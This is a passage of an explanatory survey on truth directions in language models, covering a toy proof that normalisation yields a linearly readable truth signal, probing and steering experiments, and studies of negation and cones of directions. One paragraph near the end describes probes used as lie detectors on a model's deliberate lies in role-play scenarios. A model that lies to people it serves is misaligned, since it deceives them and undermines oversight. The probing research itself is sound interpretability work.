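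Barenholtz reanalysed four cases, including emotion and pain but not truth. The pain result is a helpful comparison because being about pain, like being true, is a property of a whole sentence. Averaged word vectors separated sentences describing pain from controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, because painful situations tend to involve different words. True and false statements about cities can use exactly the same words, so word associations are a much weaker objection to a truth probe on that kind of data than to a probe for pain or location.

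### Facts about a subject at layer 0

An embedding might hold more specific facts than a rough location. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work in a one-layer transformer. In its construction, a person's embedding is made of blocks, one for each kind of fact. Marie Curie's embedding would have "Warsaw" in its place-of-birth block and "physicist" in its occupation block. An MLP then selects the block relevant to the question.

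In small models trained on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, the learned embeddings came to encode those facts linearly. If the embeddings had enough dimensions, a separate linear map for each kind of fact recovered the answers almost perfectly, including for subjects left out when fitting the map. When the embeddings were frozen at random values during training, the same test gave only chance accuracy.

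Pretrained models hold much less at layer 0. The researchers tested five, ranging in size from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, on 4,610 real entities and 42 kinds of fact. For each kind of fact, they fitted a linear map from the vector at the last token of the subject's name to the unembedding row of the answer's first token. They then ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the map's output. They scored these rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so always ranking the correct answer second would give 0.5.

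Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

| Subjects | Layer 0 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The layer-0 scores probably overstate how much information the embeddings contain about individual subjects. The facts about people include gender, religion and main language, and a map that always ranked the most common answer first would score fairly well on those.

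The gap between layer 0 and later layers also depends on the model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sentences stating the same real-world facts. The linear map ranked the right answer first 71% of the time at layer 0, compared with 52% after the model's single layer. With only one layer, much of the knowledge ended up in the embeddings. A version that gave each entity a single token exceeded 97%.

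Even an embedding this rich in facts does not encode whether a statement is true. In "Marie Curie was born in London", the embedding for "Curie" might point towards "Warsaw", while "London" has its own embedding at a later position. The model has to combine the two embeddings to detect the mismatch, and at layer 0 attention has not yet moved any information between positions.

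## How a transformer computes a truth signal from token embeddings

Attention can bring "Paris" and "France" together at one position. But if a layer only adds up what each word contributes, a linear probe still can't separate true pairs from false ones, for the same reason it fails on summed token embeddings. A non-linear step has to compare the two words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al.) shows that the normalisation step already in transformers can do this.

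The proof uses a one-layer model small enough to work through by hand. The model keeps input embeddings and unembeddings in separate coordinates, so we can see exactly how its truth direction relates to each.

### Why tracking truth helps prediction

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth still helps it predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim later in the same text that the Earth is flat.

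Each training example has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, as in "Paris France Rome Italy". Every subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$, so $g(\text{Paris})$ is France. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are random, so if the first attribute is wrong, the second is random too.

Suppose half the examples are true and there are 512 attributes. After "Paris Japan Rome", a model that ignores the first pair should give "Italy" a probability of about 0.5. A model that checks the first pair can give "Italy" only 1/512 here, and almost 1 after "Paris France Rome". As the number of attributes grows, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

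$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits for each second attribute. That is 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$ and only 0.08 bits when $\rho = 0.99$.

The evidence that real text works this way is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The company did not sign the contract", the signing is labelled certain-false even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster in news articles, which is not quite the same as false statements clustering.

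### A one-layer model with separate coordinates

The model has $N$ subjects and $N$ attributes, and its vectors have $4N + 3$ entries, or 83 when $N = 20$. The first $2N$ entries are for input embeddings. For example, $e_{\text{Paris}}$ has a 1 in the entry for Paris and 0 everywhere else. Three entries mark the position in the sequence. The last $2N$ are for unembeddings, so $u_{\text{France}}$ and $e_{\text{France}}$ have their 1s in different entries. The model's score for "France" as the next token is the normalised vector's value in the entry where $u_{\text{France}}$ has its 1.

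Attention gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a value matrix $W$, averages the results and adds the average to the current vector. The model then divides the sum by its Euclidean norm. The model has no MLP, and training changes only $W$.

The trained $W$ has a simple structure. Leaving aside its effect on the position vectors, it acts on subjects and attributes as follows:

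$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}$$

$$W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

The four coefficients are positive, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that attribute $y$ belongs to. For "Paris", $W$ subtracts the embedding of Paris and raises the score of "France". For "France", it does the reverse, adding the embedding of Paris and lowering the score of "France". A position that attends to both words receives a multiple of the sum of these two vectors. With the subject terms in one bracket and the attribute terms in the other, the sum is

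$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big)$$

With all four coefficients set to 1, this gives:

| Pair | $\zeta$ | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | $0$ | 0 |
| Tokyo, Japan | $0$ | 0 |
| Paris, Japan | $-e_{\text{Paris}} + e_{\text{Tokyo}} + u_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Japan}}$ | 4 |
| Tokyo, France | $-e_{\text{Tokyo}} + e_{\text{Paris}} + u_{\text{Japan}} - u_{\text{France}}$ | 4 |

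The four terms cancel for a true pair, giving a squared length of 0, but fall in four different coordinates for a false pair, giving $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. With other coefficients, a true pair's squared length may not be 0, but it is always smaller than a false pair's, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

### Turning a length into a direction

A linear probe can't use this difference in length directly. In the table, the two false vectors are exact opposites, and the true pairs are at 0, midway between them. For any probe direction, the score at 0 is the average of the two false vectors' scores, so the true pairs can't score higher than both false pairs or lower than both.

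Normalisation changes this. At the position of $y$, the vector before normalisation is

$$v = e_y + p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\zeta(x,y),$$

where $p_2$ is the vector that marks the second position. (This assumes that the contributions $W$ makes from the position vectors cancel, as they do when two further coefficients are equal.) For a true pair, only $e_y$ and $p_2$ remain, and the squared length is $1 + 1 = 2$. For a false pair it is $2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 4 = 3$.

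Before normalisation, the $p_2$ entry is 1 for every pair and so carries no information. After the model divides by the length, it is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for a true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for a false one. A probe that reads this one entry, with a threshold of 0.64, gets every pair right. (The published proof drops the factor of ½ when it computes the lengths, which would give 6 instead of 3 for the false pair, but the conclusion is the same.)

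Theorem 2 in the paper states that a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones at this position if the model uses normalisation and $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ is not zero. Without normalisation, no linear probe can do so, whatever the coefficients. Normalisation is necessary here partly because the model has no other non-linear step. A full transformer also has MLPs and attention weights that depend on the text, and either might make the comparison instead.

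The truth direction in this proof is $p_2$, a position vector. Its dot product with every token embedding and every unembedding vector is 0. Someone who looked for this direction among the rows of $E$ or $U$ would find nothing, even though it classifies the activations perfectly.

The model's predictions also change with the truth of the first pair. Suppose the next subject is "Rome". Attention adds $u_{\text{Italy}}$, along with whatever $\zeta$ left behind. After "Paris France", "Italy" alone has the highest score. After "Paris Japan", nothing has cancelled $u_{\text{France}}$, so "France" and "Italy" tie for the highest score. The vector is also longer, so normalisation shrinks both scores and flattens the probabilities further. This brings the predictions closer to correct, because the second attribute is random after a false pair.

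### Where the cancellation comes from

Ravfogel and colleagues derived the structure of $W$ from three steps of gradient descent, in a version of the model without position vectors. The first step, on predicting $y$ from $x$, makes $W$ add $u_{g(x)}$, which in effect memorises the facts. The second makes $W$ subtract $e_x$, which doesn't help the prediction. Because the model divides each vector by its length, shrinking that part makes the useful part larger. The third step, on predicting $y'$, makes $W$ use $y$ to cancel what remains of the first subject, which no longer helps the prediction.

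Almost all of the gradient in these steps comes from true examples. In theory, the cancellation should therefore appear even when every training example is true ($\rho = 1$), and in the toy model it did. The trained model separated true pairs from false ones although its training data contained only true pairs. A truth signal doesn't improve prediction on such data, so the truth co-occurrence hypothesis can't explain this model's truth direction, which is a by-product of the cancellation.

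The result reverses if the model also learns where to attend. When all its training data were true, a model with trainable attention quickly learned to attend only to the current token. Information about the first pair then never reached the second subject, and no truth direction appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues traced this to the gradient, which reduces attention to the first subject because such attention raises the score of that subject's attribute, usually the wrong answer for the second subject. They note that their calculation doesn't explain why a truth direction still appears when some of the data are false. The co-occurrence hypothesis may explain this, because in that case attending to the first pair helps the model predict the second attribute.

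### Training the whole model

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained every part of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. The vectors had 256 entries, and 99% of the examples were true. During training, the researchers fitted probes to tell whether the first pair was true, using equal numbers of true and false pairs.

Probes performed at chance on the input embeddings and on the vectors after attention but before normalisation. A probe could separate true from false only after normalisation, as the theory predicts.

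Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the memorised attribute a probability of nearly 1, even after a false pair. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. Raising the share of true examples to 99.9% delayed the truth encoding but did not prevent it.

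The signal was easiest to read just after the statement ended. Ravfogel and colleagues report a final AUC of 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57 at the first attribute, where the pair ends. A probe placed only on a statement's last token could therefore miss a signal that the model computes one token later. The AUC at the second subject also depended on vector size and the number of facts. It was about 0.5 with 32-entry vectors, and with 64-entry vectors it fell from 0.92 to 0.75 as the number of facts rose from 512 to 4,096.

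In four of five three-layer runs, the model instead computed the signal at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject in the next layer.

Training can also move part of the work into the input table. In one run that started from the separate coordinates, the learned embeddings were approximately

$$\tilde e_{\text{Paris}} = e_{\text{Paris}} - e_{\text{France}}, \qquad \tilde e_{\text{France}} = e_{\text{France}} - e_{\text{Paris}}.$$

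These are exact opposites, so even before attention, the embeddings add up to 0 only for a true pair. But this is again a difference in length, which a linear probe on the summed embeddings can't detect.

To get closer to ordinary language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with MLPs on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where someone was born. They made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type, then paired each sentence with another of the same truth value. The models again memorised the facts first and encoded truth later. By the end of training, probes on the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But they trained each model on only one kind of fact, so this doesn't show that a single direction would work for several kinds.

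### Evidence from larger models

All of these models learned from text designed so that the statements in each pair were either both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues also used CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak to test Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. Linear probes classified the sentences as true or false with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers.

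In the next experiment, other sentences came before the one the model had to complete. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower than it did after true ones. Steering the model by adding three times the difference between the mean true and mean false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

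Both results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis, but they don't reveal how Llama computes the signal. The most direct check on that used Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Here the probes had to tell whether the preceding sentences were true or false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
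| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the truth signal improves gradually while the model is still memorising, with no abrupt second phase, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similarly gradual improvement in OLMo-3 7B. With a million training labels, a truth probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage. The model does need some training to produce this signal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random ones.

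In Pythia, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the truth signal grew over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation itself creates the separation. They present their mechanism as one possibility and expect large models to use others.

Work on other models also suggests a different mechanism from the toy one. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a right or a wrong one-word answer to the same question and measured how each answer shifted the activations. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the two shifts had almost the same average length, usually within 2%, but pointed in increasingly different directions up to the middle layers. This result isn't decisive, since the two answers are different words and an early difference in length could have become a difference in direction by the middle layers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*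 (2026) describes two truth signals, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that is largely independent of that flow. The toy mechanism resembles only the first, since it compares an attribute with an earlier subject.

The toy data also define the "correct" attribute as the one that most often follows a subject, while falsehoods are random. By that definition, a widespread misconception would count as true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models can tell surprising truths from common misconceptions after seeing examples in which the truth was obvious. The models did not improve steadily at this during training.

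Models also reject random errors more easily than systematic ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly, then measured their preference for correct solutions, with 50% meaning no preference. An 86-million-parameter model scored 59% when the errors were random. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of every size tested scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the length of the solutions.

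### Which components build the signal

The toy model has no MLPs, so it can't be used to study how much attention and MLPs each contribute to the truth signal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using only the CounterFact dataset. The models could complete only 26% to 42% of a sample of facts from the dataset, which means the models had not learned many of the facts.

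Vicidomini paired true and false sentences that differ in one answer, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. The activations came from the full stop that ended every sentence, so the AUC at layer 0 was exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer, and the AUC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models.

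At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention's output gave a higher AUC than the MLP's in all 14 models, but in four the gap was below 0.03, the smallest difference Vicidomini counted as real. The table shows five of the models. Its last three columns are from an experiment that switched off one component for the next three layers and measured the AUC, refitting the direction each time.

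| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Three layers later | Same, MLPs off | Same, attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.536 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.555 | 0.664 | 0.527 |

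Attention's larger contribution fits the toy model, where attention brings the subject and attribute together. But it is also partly a result of measuring at the full stop, because information from the rest of the sentence can reach that position only through attention. Even if an MLP at the answer word had compared the answer with the subject, the result would have reached the full stop as part of attention's output.

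The relative contributions of attention and the MLPs also depend on which property the direction represents. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied a direction that separated real entities from invented ones, and found that the MLPs contributed 5.66 times as much to the separation as attention did.

After the best layer, the MLPs make truth harder to read. Switching them off raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models that Vicidomini tested this way, while switching off attention usually lowered it.

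When Vicidomini fitted the direction just before a layer's MLP acted, that MLP's output generally pointed to the false side of the direction, while attention's output pointed to the true side. The larger of two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP units, was an exception at its best layer. An earlier measurement had shown the MLP's output pointing to the true side at the best layer and to the false side one layer later in 13 of the 14 models, and to the false side at both layers in phi-2. The true-side result at the best layer was largely an artefact, because the direction came from activations that already contained that MLP's output.

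MLPs do not simply erase the truth signal. Vicidomini removed only the part of the MLP's output along the truth direction, one layer at a time, in six models. This raised the AUC in 17 of 18 cases, but by an average of only 0.014, far less than switching the MLPs off did. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. In three models, removing everything except the part along the truth direction lowered the AUC in later layers by 0.02 to 0.03, so those layers were using some of what the MLP had added.

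Most of these MLPs multiply a set of numbers called the value by another set called the gate, which controls how much of the value passes through. Vicidomini froze each in turn at its average across the true and false sentences in a pair, so that it was the same for both. Freezing the value restored more of the truth signal than freezing the gate in six of seven models, all except TinyLlama.

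## Truth directions measured in residual-stream activations

The best-known evidence for truth directions comes from activations, usually those in the residual stream at the end of a statement, not from the input embedding matrix.

### The first probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics and recorded the activations of two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, at five layers. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For OPT-6.7b, the classifier was most accurate at the 20th of 32 layers, where it averaged 71% and ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result showed that the activations hold information about truth, but not that a single direction carries it.

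Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes–no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It takes the activation at the last token of each text, usually from the last layer, and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" vectors and the average of the "No" texts from the "No" vectors. A linear probe then assigns the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

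$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Neither term depends on which text is true, so CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50%.

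CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Many of the questions were about the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so "true" here mostly means "correctly answered". GPT-J, the only model of the five that processes text from left to right as LLaMA does, scored 61.7%.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, taken before the model adds them to the residual stream. They then shifted these outputs to make the model's answers more truthful.

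Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA 30b. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on ordinary statements and tested it on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data didn't fix the problem for negated scientific facts.

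The CCS probes failed in a different way. The linear ones reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but labelled only 53% to 56% of statements correctly. They had found a feature other than truth that differed consistently between a statement and its negation.

### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Marks and Tegmark suspected that some of the earlier data was too messy to settle the question. They built sets of simple statements, where each set used one template and covered one topic, and also tested on harder sets from other researchers.

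| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | 354 |
| Negated cities and negated translations | The city of Paris is not in France. | 1,496 and 354 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 each |
| Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | It is the case both that… and that… | 1,500 each |
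| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | 31,960 |
| Likely text | Nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 |

Wording cues can inflate a layer-0 probe's score, so the way the statements were built matters. For the false city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew each country as often as it occurred in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" statements, the two halves are true independently, each with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 71%), so both are true half the time.

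### Finding the positions that matter

Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which activations affect LLaMA-2-13B's answer. They replaced activations in the Chicago prompt, one at a time, with those from a "Toronto" version, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

Three groups of activations had a clear effect:

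- **The entity name.** These activations are over "Chicago" and probably encode which city the statement is about.
- **The end of the statement.** These are over "Canada" and the full stop.
- **The final position.** These are at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. If you apply the unembedding matrix to them, the highest-scoring tokens are words like "true" and "TRUE".

Swapping the vectors at the city name at layer 0 is the same as editing the text, so an effect there was guaranteed. The effect at the end of the statement is more interesting because both prompts have the same word and full stop there, so any difference between the activations must have come from the city name through attention.

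Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these activations store whether the statement is true. Patching can't confirm this, because it replaces all 5,120 numbers at once. The new vector might instead contain the name "Toronto", which later layers might compare with "Canada". The pattern also varies with model size. LLaMA-2-70B collects information over the full stop for statements about cities, but not for Spanish translations.

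They next gave the model statements without examples or a question, and plotted the activations over the full stop. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the true/false labels. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the top two components. When they used the last word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" appeared together.

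In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both. This fits Garg's finding that transfer between the two sets failed in the 13B model.

### Difference in means, with and without a correction

If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean true and false activations, the mass-mean probe has the direction $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ and the output $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$. A second version allows for other features that vary in the data. It uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the entries of the vectors vary together around each group's mean:

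$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

For a small example, suppose that four true statements have the vectors $(5, 3)$, $(-1, -3)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and that four false ones have the same vectors with the signs reversed. The means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so $\theta = (4, 0)$. Around those means, the two entries tend to rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta = \left(\tfrac{20}{9}, -\tfrac{16}{9}\right)$$

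The scores of the true statements are:

| Vector | Score with $\theta$ | Score with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(5, 3)$ | 20 | 5.8 |
| $(-1, -3)$ | −4 | 3.1 |
| $(3, -1)$ | 12 | 8.4 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | 0.4 |

The false statements have the same scores with the signs reversed. The plain probe misclassifies the second statement and its false counterpart, so it gets six of the eight right. The corrected probe gets all eight right.

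However, the plain direction is better for steering. Adding $(4, 0)$ to any of the false vectors produces one of the true vectors. For example, $(1, 3)$ becomes $(5, 3)$. Moving a false vector any distance along the corrected direction never produces one of the true vectors. So the direction that classifies best may not be the direction in which true and false activations differ.

Logistic regression tends to find the corrected direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two directions are the same given unlimited data and two groups that follow normal distributions with the same covariance. In their experiments, they used the correction only when testing on the same kind of statement as in training, since $\Sigma$ may differ for other kinds.

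### Transfer to other statements

The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, which Garg compared with a text-only classifier, didn't depend on how the probes were trained. In the 13B and 70B models, accuracy was over 95% with every training method Marks and Tegmark used. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model.

Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy. Adding negated city statements helped mainly on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on the other datasets, although they look nothing like number comparisons.

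Language models are trained mainly to predict text, so a probe could also be detecting whether a statement is *probable*. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary statements because truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement, at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about translations. Negation reverses the relationship. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about translations, so a probe that detected only probability should do badly on both.

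Marks and Tegmark checked whether truth probes detect only probability by training other probes on text labeled by whether its last token is probable. These probes did well on ordinary translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. The probes trained on true and false statements must therefore have used something in addition to probability.

### Steering the model's answer

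To see whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled $\theta$ so that adding it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. The test statements were all about Spanish translations, a topic absent from all the training sets.

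Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ in the model's answers, with $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after steering. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) for turning false into true is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

For example, if $PD^-$ is −0.6, $PD^+$ is 0.4, and steering raises the value for false statements to 0.25, the NIE is $0.85 / 1 = 0.85$. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just as it treats true ones. The NIE for turning true into false is calculated the same way, with the roles reversed.

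| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
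| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best direction for LLaMA-2-13B, found from statements about cities and their negations, had an effect of 0.85 one way and 0.97 the other. In that model, difference in means always beat logistic regression, often by a lot, even though the probes classified translations about equally well. The two-number example suggests why. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and for some data logistic regression was better at turning true into false.

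The likely-text result is hard to explain if these directions represent truth. In the 13B model, a direction that Marks and Tegmark took from nonfactual text had an effect of 0.70 when used to make the model treat false statements as true, far more than the 0.26 for the direction from both kinds of number comparison. Yet the likely-text probes distinguished true statements from false ones poorly.

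Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translation statements. If so, the experiment can't cleanly separate a truth direction from a probability direction. Steering on negated translations would be a better test, because a probability direction should push those answers the wrong way.

Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly a direction affects the answer.

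### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why probes fail on negation. They used activations over the full stop, mainly from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, for statements on six topics. They modelled each activation as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for that dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They call $t_G$ the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

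The product $\tau p$ has a simple meaning:

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

It is 1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So $t_P$ could simply encode whether the city and country match. Marks and Tegmark had suspected a similar feature, one for "close association".

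A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, since $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are always equal there. Difference in means gives it the direction $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements, the true and false means differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The gap between their scores is therefore proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

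If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe tends to work on negated statements too. If they have the same length, true and false negated statements get the same average score. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. When the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels and difference in means gives $2t_G$.

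Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions with one topic left out at a time, then tested them on that topic. $t_G$ was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

They also tried to count the truth-related dimensions by averaging the true and false activations separately for each dataset and running PCA on the averages. Two components explained over 60% of the variance for affirmative and negated statements, and adding statements with "and" and "or" didn't produce a significant third component. But there were only twelve averages for each type of statement, and other types might add more dimensions. After they removed both directions, a linear probe could still separate true from false city statements, so the activations also contain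 topic-specific cues.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from $t_G$ and a direction for whether a statement is negated. On unseen topics it scored 94%, about the same as logistic regression. On "and" and "or" statements it scored 75%, compared with 70% for logistic regression. They also tested it on LLaMA3-8B's replies in role-playing scenarios, such as one where an estate agent may or may not have a reason to hide termites. It classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truths correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

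### Cones of directions

Yu and colleagues asked how many different directions can change a model's answer about a fact. They looked for a *cone*, which is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and not all zero,}$$

of $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every direction in the cone should have the same effect on the model.

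Researchers asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. They then trained vectors with the goal that adding one would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing one would make it answer "No" to true statements, with little change in its replies to unrelated instructions either way. To remove a unit vector $v$, they subtracted the component along $v$ from each activation $x$, replacing $x$ with $x - v(v^\top x)$ at every layer and position.

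They then sampled 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often the answer switched. The figures are percentages:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

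In the larger models, five perpendicular directions and most mixtures of them could switch the answer, so a direction that controls the answer may not be the only one.

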